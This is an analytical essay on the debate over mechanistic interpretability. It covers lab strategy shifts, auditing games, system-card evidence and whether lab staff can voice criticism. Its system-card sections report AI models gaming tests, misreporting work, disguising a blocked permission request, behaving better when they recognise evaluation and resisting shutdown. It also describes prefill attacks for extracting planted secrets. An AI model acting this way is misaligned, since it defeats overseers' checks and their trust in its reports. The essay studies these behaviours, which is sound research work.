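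The other reply gave a reason to put more trust in model internals than Nanda did. Simple questions can expose a hidden goal in a model that researchers have trained to have one. But companies put far more effort into making their released models sound friendly than researchers put into these test models, so a released model's words may reveal much less than its activations. This is a good reason to be cautious about experiments in which a black-box method wins easily. However, training a model on an interpretability tool's findings could make its activations uninformative too.

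Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Amodei expected developers to use scans alongside other techniques, and a commenter noted that Anthropic had publicly favoured a mixture of approaches since 2023. They disagree about how much a clean scan would prove. Amodei wants scans to be a key part of how Anthropic decides to test and deploy its most capable models. If Nanda is right, a clean scan should make a developer somewhat less worried, but wouldn't come close to justifying a release by itself.

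### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now called its approach pragmatic interpretability and urged more researchers, inside and outside companies, to adopt it.

The team gave two kinds of reason. The first was disappointment with ambitious interpretability work, including its own. SAEs still left errors in the activations they reconstructed, and these errors showed "no signs of going away". When researchers disable one component of a network to find out what it does, other components may compensate, which makes the result misleading. Existing techniques struggled most with the models that now matter, which reason at length and take many actions with outside tools.

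The other reason was that models had become more worth studying. Researchers had speculated for years that a model might notice it was being tested and behave better, but they saw little sign of this before 2025. They could now study this and other worrying behaviours in real models, and they had better ways to plant such behaviours in them.

The team also thought it had misjudged its own progress. In 2024 it spent much of its time improving SAEs, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. In six months of that work, it learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation. It learned much more when it used SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful requests, because it had made predictions that turned out to be wrong.

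It therefore wants every project to have a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. Its main example works as follows:

1. Developers want to know how well aligned future models are.
2. They can't find out if those models behave differently when tested, so researchers should try to prevent this.
3. The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and suppress that behaviour.

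Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about whether the larger goal is closer. The team warned that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely. A proxy task can also test understanding. If researchers believe that a single direction in the activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, they can predict that removing it will make the model comply, then remove it and check.

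The team recommends that researchers still follow their curiosity, but for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm the findings. It also recommends starting every task with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes, and developing something more complicated only if those fail. Nanda had told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

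The team followed this rule when it studied models that resisted shutdown, and stopped investigating once clearer instructions made Google's Gemini comply every time. But Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions. Unclear instructions were enough to explain Gemini's resistance, but other models may resist for other reasons. Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't check, because they had no access to the Codex models' internals.

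Google DeepMind acknowledges that much of this work isn't mechanistic interpretability. The team used to require that its work both use a model's internals and aim to explain the model, but now either is enough. It also no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. The team's own list of objections includes whether it is giving up. It answered "Maybe?", meaning that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making advanced AI go well.

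Here the team concedes much to Segerie, who thought that people could probably reach any goal better without interpretability. But Segerie made a general prediction about which methods would work best, whereas the team wants researchers to choose problems where studying a model's internals seems likely to help, and then test whether it does. The team described ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not call for it to stop, although it wants to judge that work by what people can do with the results.

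### A defence of full understanding from OpenAI

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that the views were his own. He wants researchers to fully understand how neural networks work, and thinks the field has made more progress toward this than people who have moved to pragmatic work suggest.

Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger, a program that lets a programmer stop software and inspect everything it is doing. Programmers without one often insert commands that print a few values at a time, and slowly piece together a picture that may be wrong. A debugger may let them notice several false assumptions at once. He thinks researchers especially need this kind of understanding for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where different explanations predict the same behaviour.

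His other reason is that advanced AI may look very different from today's models, and a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares such a developer to someone who fixes software by switching settings on and off until the problem disappears.

Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but he would get it from stricter versions of the test in which an explanation replaces part of the model. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means that full understanding is still a very long way off.

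Gao's best evidence is a comparison with the Mary and John circuit from 2022. That circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in all, and it left out another major type of component. Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and someone could often fully understand the resulting circuit in a day. But they did this by training new models designed to have few connections. Gao thought they could probably extend the technique to existing models. For now, the result shows that people can build a small model that is easier to explain, which doesn't help anyone inspect the model a company is about to release.

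A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argued, the goal is impossible, because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold. Allowing plenty of time for each question doesn't solve this, since hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make any answer wrong. And if a well-supported answer is good enough, the commenter couldn't see how the goal differed from the pragmatic one. The commenter was putting Greenblatt's problem to an insider. Gao had conceded in the post that full understanding might not be possible, but argued that it was worth attempting because the benefit would be very large if it succeeded.

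Another commenter offered a better reason to keep making that bet. Pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and use it to choose or correct models, which favours models whose signal is harder to detect. Researchers who understood what had gone wrong might be able to fix the cause, and a deep explanation might also be harder for a model to evade. The commenter thought such work could succeed with ten years of effort, and perhaps a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited today. This is a reasonable case for funding some of the work, provided there are ten years in which to do it.

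### The auditing game

Amodei cited Anthropic's auditing game, an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. More than one team succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

The exercise meets one of Casper's demands, because the investigators didn't know what they were looking for and the organisers could check their answer. Google DeepMind cites it as a good proxy task for understanding a model, but also identifies a weakness. A small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious ones used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" (a search for text by meaning). The team thought it highly unclear whether this would work on a real case.

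Its criticism matters because ordinary software can search text by meaning without examining the model under investigation. A team that found those documents with an SAE would have shown that the SAE works as a search tool, but a simpler search might have done just as well. And if a model develops a bad goal by accident, its training data may contain no document that describes the goal.

A black-box attack can also be effective against planted secrets. The investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer, for example "My secret plan is", and lets the model finish the sentence. Google DeepMind's team reported that such attacks were the best available way to extract secret knowledge from models. The auditing game is therefore good evidence that people can find a planted flaw with interpretability's help, but much weaker evidence that they need that help. A stronger test would remove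 the telltale documents, give every team the same behavioural tools, and give only half the teams access to the activations.

Black-box methods may not keep their advantage, however. One commenter under Google DeepMind's post argued that finishing a model's sentence for it works because current models don't check for it. Researchers could test this by teaching a model about these attacks and then comparing the methods again.

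### Internal evidence before release

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and what risks they found. Anthropic has used these cards to report what it found inside its models as well as how they behaved. The value of the evidence from inside the models depends on whether ordinary tests would have revealed the same thing, which varies from case to case.

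When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

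The model sometimes said it thought it was in a test, so researchers could suspect a problem without looking inside it. But they needed access to its internals to change that belief. The black-box alternative is to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. Google DeepMind thinks this will be very hard, partly because models can recognise text written by other language models. Its team couldn't think of a method it expected to beat steering here, though this is an informed judgement rather than the result of a comparison.

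The 8% figure is also hard to interpret. The direction that Lindsey's team subtracted might include ideas about good and bad behaviour as well as about tests. If so, removing it could cause misbehaviour that the model would never show in real use. Google DeepMind's researchers considered this possibility and didn't think it had happened. But several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. Choosing a direction because it produced more blackmail would be assuming the conclusion, and Lindsey warned against doing so.

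Even if the result holds, it gives little support to the most elaborate interpretability methods, because SAEs did no better than the single pair of prompts despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind classifies the technique as a use of model internals but not as interpretability, since it was meant to control the model rather than explain it.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) uses evidence from the model's internals more widely. In one episode, an earlier version of the model tried to start a process with elevated permissions, and an automatic safeguard blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, and a further safeguard stopped it. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during this and similar episodes. Anthropic concluded that the versions involved knew their actions were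 deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

Black-box monitoring had already caught the behaviour, and disguising a request after accepting that it was rightly blocked is fairly good evidence of intent. The features help most in ambiguous episodes, but Segerie's objection to lists of features applies here too. A feature for concealment might be active because the model recognises that its action *looks* like concealment, so the feature is a reason to investigate further but does not prove that the model is concealing anything.

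Claude Mythos Preview's activations sometimes suggested that it suspected a test when nothing it wrote did. In one conversation, a simulated user hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model's written reasoning treated the user as a real person in distress, but an analysis of its activations described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". According to an analysis of the model's system card on the website Failure First, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test.

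People reading those transcripts couldn't have found this, so it is the clearest case in which examining a model's internals may have revealed something new. But much of the evidence comes from an *activation verbaliser*, a language model that describes another model's activations in English. Its developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular description, and that the verbaliser might draw its own inferences and describe things that aren't there. Because activations carry a lot of information about a conversation, a verbaliser might recognise a typical test scenario from them and report that the model suspects a test when the model doesn't.

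Steering provides a partial check because it changes the model rather than relying on a description. Anthropic found three directions: one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. When it suppressed these directions in an early version of Mythos, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

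To check that the steering itself wasn't causing the change, Anthropic repeated the experiment with directions from unrelated pairs of prompts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. This control is useful, but it can't rule out the possibility raised about Sonnet 4.5, that a direction for recognising tests also contains some of the model's caution about doing harm. Anthropic could have tested that by suppressing a direction for caution unrelated to tests.

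In a third group of cases, Claude Mythos Preview cheated during training, and the verbaliser described thoughts about whoever would grade its work. The model had to complete one task without macros (small automatic programs). It used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script, which the verbaliser described as an attempt to mislead automatic checks. In another task, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

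A person or another language model reading these scripts would have caught both. The internal evidence adds only a possible motive, which isn't very surprising in the second case because the instructions said most of the model's reward would come from passing the tests. Anthropic also didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

In the second case, two of Anthropic's own tools gave conflicting results. The verbaliser described thoughts about grading at roughly one token in ten. No SAE feature for grading was active, though one for knowingly breaking rules was. A year after Amodei set his target for 2027, Anthropic still relied on judgement to decide which result to trust. It chose the verbaliser's and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned a grading feature. That may be right, since SAEs easily miss rare features. But if developers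 accept whichever tool finds something and explain away the one that doesn't, they need to know how often the first raises a false alarm.

Anthropic also noticed that when the model repeatedly failed at a task, its internal representations of desperation grew stronger, then weakened once it cheated. Ordinary monitoring would reveal the cheating but not the build-up. If the build-up comes early enough, developers could use it as a warning, though they would first have to show that it predicts cheating better than a count of failed attempts.

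Anthropic has since made these methods routine, and it applied the same kind of analysis in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, contributed to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro by reading transcripts from the model's training. Without needing the model's activations, the team found some awareness of tests and apparent frustration, including the statement "My trust in reality is fading".

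### Objections to pragmatic interpretability

Judging interpretability by practical tasks could push out the work that distinguishes it from other methods. Researchers who use internals need extra computing and labour, and they still have to beat black-box methods that need neither. Projects that help people understand how a model works may be dropped in favour of projects that improve a score. A team could then make slower practical progress than colleagues who ignore internals, without gaining much understanding.

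Activation verbalisers illustrate the risk. A verbaliser that helps auditors find more problems succeeds at its task, but it is a black box like the model it describes, and nobody can trace its descriptions back to a mechanism in that model. An auditor might accept this when using the descriptions as leads to investigate, but it is much harder to accept when a description is itself the evidence that a model is safe.

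The team's best answer is that some tasks test understanding directly. A researcher who has misunderstood the model is likely to fail at finding a hidden goal or predicting the effect of an intervention. Such tests work when the organisers know the right answer or can observe the effect. They work less well early in a theory's development, before anyone can derive a useful prediction from it.

Richard Ngo, who had argued with Segerie about basic science in 2023, raised that problem in a comment under the post. He thinks it is nearly impossible to give a theory of impact for the most important breakthroughs in advance. In his view, Newton and Darwin would have struggled to predict how mechanics and evolution would change the world. It would have been harder still before they had invented the theories, and especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years.

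Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then said that engineers can reduce risk with methods that happen to work, but that he saw this as getting lucky. He preferred scientific work that would let people know in advance that a method would succeed, and named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah thought engineering could backfire, like almost anything else, but was clearly worth doing overall.

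Ngo's examples are of people who succeeded, so they can't show how often curiosity leads to success or how long that takes. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Google DeepMind accepted that objections like Ngo's might be right, and reported that its team disagreed about how much undirected research to do. It thought the field already had too much undirected research, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work, but admitted that this was hard to tell.

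The team's own post contains a more awkward counterexample. It introduces pragmatic interpretability with the work on Sonnet 4.5, but Lindsey's team didn't start that work with a proxy task. They started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Lindsey told Google DeepMind's researchers that he finds proxy tasks useful for checking results at the end but not particularly helpful before then. The researchers replied that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easy to find. If that explains his success, their advice to start with a task suits researchers outside the labs better than it suits Lindsey's team, whose work they most admire.

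### Whether the critics changed anything

Google DeepMind's post is direct evidence that outside critics had some influence. In it, the team thanked nine people who "articulated these points before we did and influenced our thinking". They include Casper, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Potts, but also Marks and Lindsey, who work at Anthropic. The team was especially grateful to Shah for many long discussions and for being right about many of these points well before it was. Shah had told Segerie in 2023 that he preferred to apply interpretability to practical tasks, so the team was also hearing this idea from inside the company.

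| Critic | Earlier argument | Closest point in Google DeepMind's post | Named as an influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper (February 2023) | Judge tools by useful tasks, against other methods | Measure progress on proxy tasks and compare with simple methods | Yes |
| Segerie (August 2023) | Whatever the goal, interpretability is probably not the best way to reach it | Try simple methods first, including black-box ones | No |
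| Greenblatt (December 2023) | Researchers have explained far too little of any model | Near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach | Yes |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott (May 2025) | Start from broad patterns in the activations | A simple steering vector worked best on Sonnet 4.5 | No |

The similarities in the table don't establish influence by themselves, since researchers who watch the same methods fail may reach the same conclusion independently. The list of people thanked is better evidence, but it doesn't show how much each person mattered, and it ends with "likely many others", who could include Segerie or Hendrycks. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay can't explain the team's decision to cut back its SAE research, because the team announced that decision two months before the essay appeared.

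The critics of 2023 also couldn't have given the team its main stated reasons, which were that its predictions about SAEs failed in its own experiments and that models began to show behaviours nobody had been able to study before. The critics may have helped the team interpret these events. For example, Casper's standard gave the team a ready explanation when better scores for reconstructing activations didn't lead to better tools.

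A commenter on the post, evidently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since "Most people pivot quietly". He pointed out that he had left interpretability out of his list of unsolved safety problems years earlier, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed the field's long dominance on a culture of worshipping geniuses, particularly Chris Olah.

He had predicted that the ambitious programme would disappoint, but the team didn't adopt his explanation for the disappointment. It thinks that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress. This is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases. They concluded that researchers should stop working upwards from small parts, but the team thinks people can do a lot with the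 clear structure alone. It also still values SAEs as a way to discover things nobody was looking for.

There is less evidence that outside critics influenced the other labs. Gao was responding to researchers who had moved to pragmatic work, and the tests he recommends measure whether explanations are accurate, not whether they are useful, as Casper had asked. Amodei named no outside critic in the body of his essay. Anthropic's auditing game resembles the planted-flaw tests that Casper's team had run two years earlier, and it came within a year of his complaint that the company wasn't testing SAEs on practical problems. But Amodei didn't say where the idea came from, and Anthropic already had Hubinger's stress-testing team. Planning documents dated before the game could show whether Casper's complaint influenced it.

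## Whether independence allows criticism that lab staff cannot voice

Lab staff have publicly conceded many of the outside critics' points. Outsiders would still be needed if employees can't safely make other points. This is plausible, because a lab's interpretability team relies on the company for its salaries, computing power and models. But many of the critics also rely on labs, in ways that aren't obvious from their job titles.

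### Four kinds of independence

A critic is independent in *employment* if no frontier lab pays them, and in *funding* if their budget doesn't come from a lab or from anyone with a stake in the field's success. They are independent in *access* if they can run the experiments they need without a lab's permission, and in *career prospects* if they don't expect to need a lab later for a job, a joint project or a reference.

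A person can be independent in some of these ways but not others. A doctoral student who studies Google's open models on a government grant and hopes to work at Anthropic is independent in employment and funding, but not in access or career prospects. A former lab employee who still owns shares in the lab is independent in employment but not financially.

| Critic | Employment | Funding | Access | Career prospects |
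|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | MIT | University | Mostly judged published work | Later wrote a paper with staff of two labs |
| Segerie | EffiSciences | Nonprofit | Judged published work | No obvious tie to a lab |
| Greenblatt | Redwood Research | Nonprofit, with grants from Open Philanthropy | Judged published work and public models | Later led a joint study with Anthropic |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Three at MIT, two at Google DeepMind | US government fellowship for one lead researcher | Models and SAEs that others had released | The senior researcher runs a lab's team |
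| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Center for AI Safety (Hendrycks) | Nonprofit, with grants from Open Philanthropy | Ran no experiments for the essay | Hendrycks advised two AI companies |

Only Segerie has no obvious tie to a lab, and even he thanked Nanda, whose list he was criticising, for feedback on the essay. Greenblatt's later work suggests that people can criticise interpretability without losing access to a lab's models. He doubted in a dialogue that interpretability was anywhere near useful, and a year later, in December 2024, he was the lead author of a study with Anthropic that used the company's models.

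The MIT-led study is the hardest to classify. Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni led the work and wrote the paper, but Kantamneni and colleagues describe Nanda as its "primary senior author", who provided leadership and direction. The project was part of the MATS training programme, where Nanda was a mentor. The team tested SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma, which used a design that co-author Senthooran Rajamanoharan had helped to develop. Because lab staff were so involved, the study is weak evidence of what outsiders can say. It is good evidence of what lab staff can say, since Rajamanoharan put his name to a finding that SAEs with a design he had helped to develop did worse than logistic regression.

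### The remark about Anthropic and its grantmakers

Near the end of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the attention given to mechanistic interpretability should depend on its track record and should not be "primarily a function of the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". An Anthropic employee or someone hoping for a grant would be unlikely to publish that sentence.

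They don't name the grantmakers or say how much money is involved. To support the charge, they would need to show that funders followed Anthropic's opinion rather than reaching the same view from the evidence. Anthropic could also have influenced the field without going through funders. Google DeepMind, which doesn't depend on grants, says its period of slow progress on SAEs began with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on the technique. If Anthropic influenced Google DeepMind's choice of research, it was probably through an exciting result.

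Hendrycks has his own interests. He advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. He took a salary of one dollar from each and said he held no shares in xAI. He also helped create representation engineering, which the essay recommends in place of mechanistic interpretability. These interests don't make his remark false, but readers should know about them.

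Funding also connects the critics to one another and to the field. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and MATS. If Hendrycks had this foundation in mind, its grants to his own organisation did not stop him from criticising it.

### Which claims lab staff make

A testable version of the claim that employment silences criticism is that lab staff avoid a criticism more often the more it would harm their employer or team. A finding that an SAE does worse than a simple probe does Google little harm and might even save it some computing power. A team that says its field gets too much money puts its own budget at risk. An employee who calls the company's interpretability research safety-washing damages the company's reputation. If this hypothesis is right, lab staff should publish technical failures freely, be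 more cautious about saying the field gets too much money, and leave accusations of safety-washing to outsiders.

| Claim | Lab staff who have made it | Outside critics who have made it |
|---|---|---|
| A technique fails | Google DeepMind's team; Gao at OpenAI | Greenblatt; Hendrycks and Hiscott; Méloux and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues |
| Simpler methods work better | Google DeepMind's team; Marks at Anthropic, about one of his own results | Casper; Segerie; Wu and colleagues |
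| The field gets too much effort | Google DeepMind's team, about SAEs; Ngo, then at OpenAI, about junior researchers | Segerie; Hendrycks and Hiscott |
| The research does harm | Nobody directly | Segerie; Casper, about Anthropic |

The published record fits this prediction fairly well. Lab staff have stated the technical criticisms at least as bluntly as outsiders have. Gao said that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, and Marks acknowledged that a much simpler method had worked well on his own example.

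Lab staff have criticized the field's use of resources more narrowly than outsiders have. Google DeepMind's team said that SAEs "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment", but it wanted interpretability researchers to work on different problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability altogether, which a lab's interpretability team could hardly request without arguing for its own closure.

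No lab employee in these debates has said that interpretability research does more harm than good. Nanda came closest when he warned that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. His warning addresses one of Segerie's worries, false confidence in a model's safety, but he was criticising what people conclude from the research and still thought the research worth doing. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind publicly replied that some of Segerie's charges would count equally against almost any work on aligning models. So the subject was not forbidden, though Shah was arguing for the side that suited his employer.

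The gap in the last row is what silencing would produce, but it could easily be chance, because few outsiders make the charge either. Of the five critics or teams in the first table, only Casper and Segerie did. If lab staff who criticise the field are just as willing, each has a two in five chance of making the charge, and three of them deciding independently would all leave it out about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). Most of the criticism from lab staff comes from a single team at Google DeepMind, so there may be fewer than three independent critics among them.

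### Contracts that forbid criticism

There is better evidence that labs have tried to restrict what their staff say, although none of it concerns interpretability in particular.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

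The following month, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Nanda, a Google DeepMind employee who had previously worked at Anthropic, signed under his own name. He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company and signed to support the principle.

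Google DeepMind's staff in Britain have since complained about a similar restriction. On 21 October 2026, the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, other employees then checked their contracts, some found the same clause, and dozens joined an internal discussion, where some posted an emoji that read "1984". Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration among the London staff.

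Google gave some ground within two weeks:

- On 30 October, an executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave.
- On 3 November, a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer forbade criticism after employment ends.

But as IBTimes UK points out, existing contracts haven't changed, and new employees still can't disparage the company while they work there. An internal promise is also weaker than an amended contract, since another executive could reverse it.

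In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show something such as a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. An employee with evidence that a misleading interpretability audit had led to the release of a dangerous model might be protected, but one who only thought that the company exaggerated its interpretability research, or spent too much on it, probably wouldn't be. Critics such as Casper and Segerie have published these opinions.

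Even an unenforceable clause may keep people quiet if they are afraid to test it. One Google employee doubted that the ban would hold up in court and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Liguori said that her colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers. Fear for their careers can stop people from speaking freely even after they leave the job.

The clause fits the pattern in the published claims, because an accusation of safety-washing is a criticism of Google and a report that linear probes beat SAEs is not. But Kirsch and Liguori criticised Google anyway, about something much more sensitive than interpretability. The clause may still have deterred people with less to say or more to lose.

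### Rules about publishing research

Companies can also control criticism by deciding which papers their researchers may publish. On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that researchers need several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) explains that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to be published.

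Most of this is about protecting commercial secrets. A researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, if it had invented the transformer now. But according to Sherwood News' summary, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is right, an employee may be unable to publish an unflattering result even about a competitor.

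All four articles repeat the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another. The report describes a company-wide policy, which might not apply to an interpretability paper unless the researchers had found something embarrassing inside Gemini or something that would help a rival build a better model.

Google DeepMind also restricts where people can go next. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers face a year of paid leave during which they can't take another job. These contracts don't forbid criticism, but a researcher whom Google is still paying has a reason to soften it. Someone who expects to wait a year for the next job may also be less willing to resign over a disagreement.

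### What lab staff have published anyway

Smith and colleagues posted their negative results on SAEs in March 2025, shortly before the report about stricter vetting appeared. The results reflected poorly on work by their own team, which had released a large set of SAEs for other researchers. They published the results as informal notes because, they explained, the material wasn't a good fit for a paper, so it may not have gone through the same review as one. The MIT-led study did become a paper, which Kantamneni and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 with its two Google DeepMind co-authors still listed.

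Neither publication would have harmed Google much. The safety report on Gemini 3 Pro is a better test, because in it Google mentioned the team's unflattering findings about its most advanced model at the time. That is hard to reconcile with a general ban on publishing such findings, though a company may be willing to disclose behaviour that is strange but not very damaging.

In a list of likely objections, the Google DeepMind team also asked whether it was arguing for its change of direction because it needed to prove itself useful to Google. It answered that it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact and believed that this was the best approach. A team under pressure would probably give the same answer, so the denial proves little. The team's second, more convincing reply was that Shlegeris, Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, none of whom worked for an AI company, had argued for much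 the same approach. Google's interests can't explain why those three held the view, though they can still help explain why it prevailed inside Google.

A second objection on the list was that the advice might not apply outside the companies. Google DeepMind admitted that it had great advantages, including frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. It said its recommendations mostly didn't rely on these, and that simple methods might help outsiders even more because such methods need less computing power and engineering. This is reasonable advice about how to do research, but it doesn't help an outsider check a claim about a model whose internals only the company can access.

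Before publishing the post, the team asked for comments from Casper, Shlegeris and several people at Anthropic. So outside critics reviewed a lab's statement about its own strategy, as Nanda had reviewed Segerie's essay two years earlier. When critics and the people they criticize read each other's drafts, critics have less reason to fear being shut out of the field. But this friendliness could also make people soften what they write, and readers can't tell from a published text what its author removed.

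Lab staff have also criticised their employers on larger questions. In July 2026, employees of the labs signed an open letter on pacing AI development, which affects the companies' main business far more directly than interpretability does. According to IBTimes UK, researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also resigned publicly in recent months over the threat AI could pose. People willing to do this seem unlikely to be afraid to call interpretability research harmful if they thought it was. But signing with many others is safer than writing alone, and executives may tolerate a warning about the whole industry or even agree with it. In September, for example, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call to slow AI development down. A charge of safety-washing against one team in one company is more personal, and its author would still have to see that team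 at work.

### People who doubt the field may never join it

Lab staff might also not raise the charge of harm because hardly any of them believe it. Someone who thinks interpretability research makes AI more dangerous is unlikely to apply for a job doing it, and staff who come to this view later will probably resign or move to other work. Those who remain might therefore never make the charge even if they could speak freely.

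Both sides have described a version of this selection. Hendrycks and Hiscott borrow an old distinction in AI research between "neats", who want a tidy and complete theory, and "scruffies", who use whatever works. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts neats, because many AI researchers are mathematically inclined and like the idea of understanding a system in detail. Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers, including its own team, are strongly biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. Selection by taste would explain why the field was slow to try simple methods, but it would affect universities as much as companies, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them.

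Selection into jobs can explain why lab staff do not argue that interpretability's successes cause harm, and its effect should be strongest for that claim. Researchers who decide that SAEs are disappointing can switch to probes and keep their posts, as Google DeepMind's team did. Researchers who decide that the whole field gets too much effort can move to another safety team, as Arthur Conmy largely did. But researchers who think the field's successes cause harm would have to stop doing interpretability research, because changing methods would not make it harmless.

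People outside the labs changed their minds too. Redwood ran its own interpretability projects, then partly moved on to other safety research. It employed two of the field's best-informed sceptics, who had tried interpretability and been disappointed. They could stay at Redwood because the nonprofit could change its whole programme. A lab's interpretability team has less freedom to do that, though Google DeepMind's team broadened its work a great deal without changing its name.

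But selection into interpretability teams explains only why those teams are silent. The labs employ many other people, including engineers who make models more capable and researchers who work on other safety methods. Many of them could think interpretability is overhyped or harmful without having to give up their own work. If they think so and don't say it, selection isn't the reason, unless people who distrust safety research avoid the labs altogether. They might also have no strong opinion, or they might not want to criticize their colleagues, which would keep them silent even if no contract required it.

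William Saunders worked on interpretability at OpenAI before he left, signed the 2024 letter under his own name, and criticised the company publicly afterwards. If he had believed that interpretability does harm but kept quiet because of his job, he could have said so then. His best-known criticism was about whether OpenAI could be trusted to handle dangerous technology responsibly. He is only one person, and he may have thought that other subjects were more urgent, but his example fits the selection explanation (people who think interpretability does harm tend not to work on it) better than the explanation that staff keep quiet.

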